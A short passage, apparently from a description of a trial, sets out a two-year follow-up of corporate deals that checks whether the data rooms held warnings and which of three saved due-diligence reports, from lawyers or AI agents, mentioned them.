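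The firm would then follow the deals for at least two years and record claims against the sellers, disputes over the price, and contracts that customers unexpectedly canceled. For each problem, a lawyer would check whether the data room had contained a warning and which of the three saved reports mentioned it. Only this part of the trial can reveal a serious issue that the lawyers, both sets of agents and the graders all missed.
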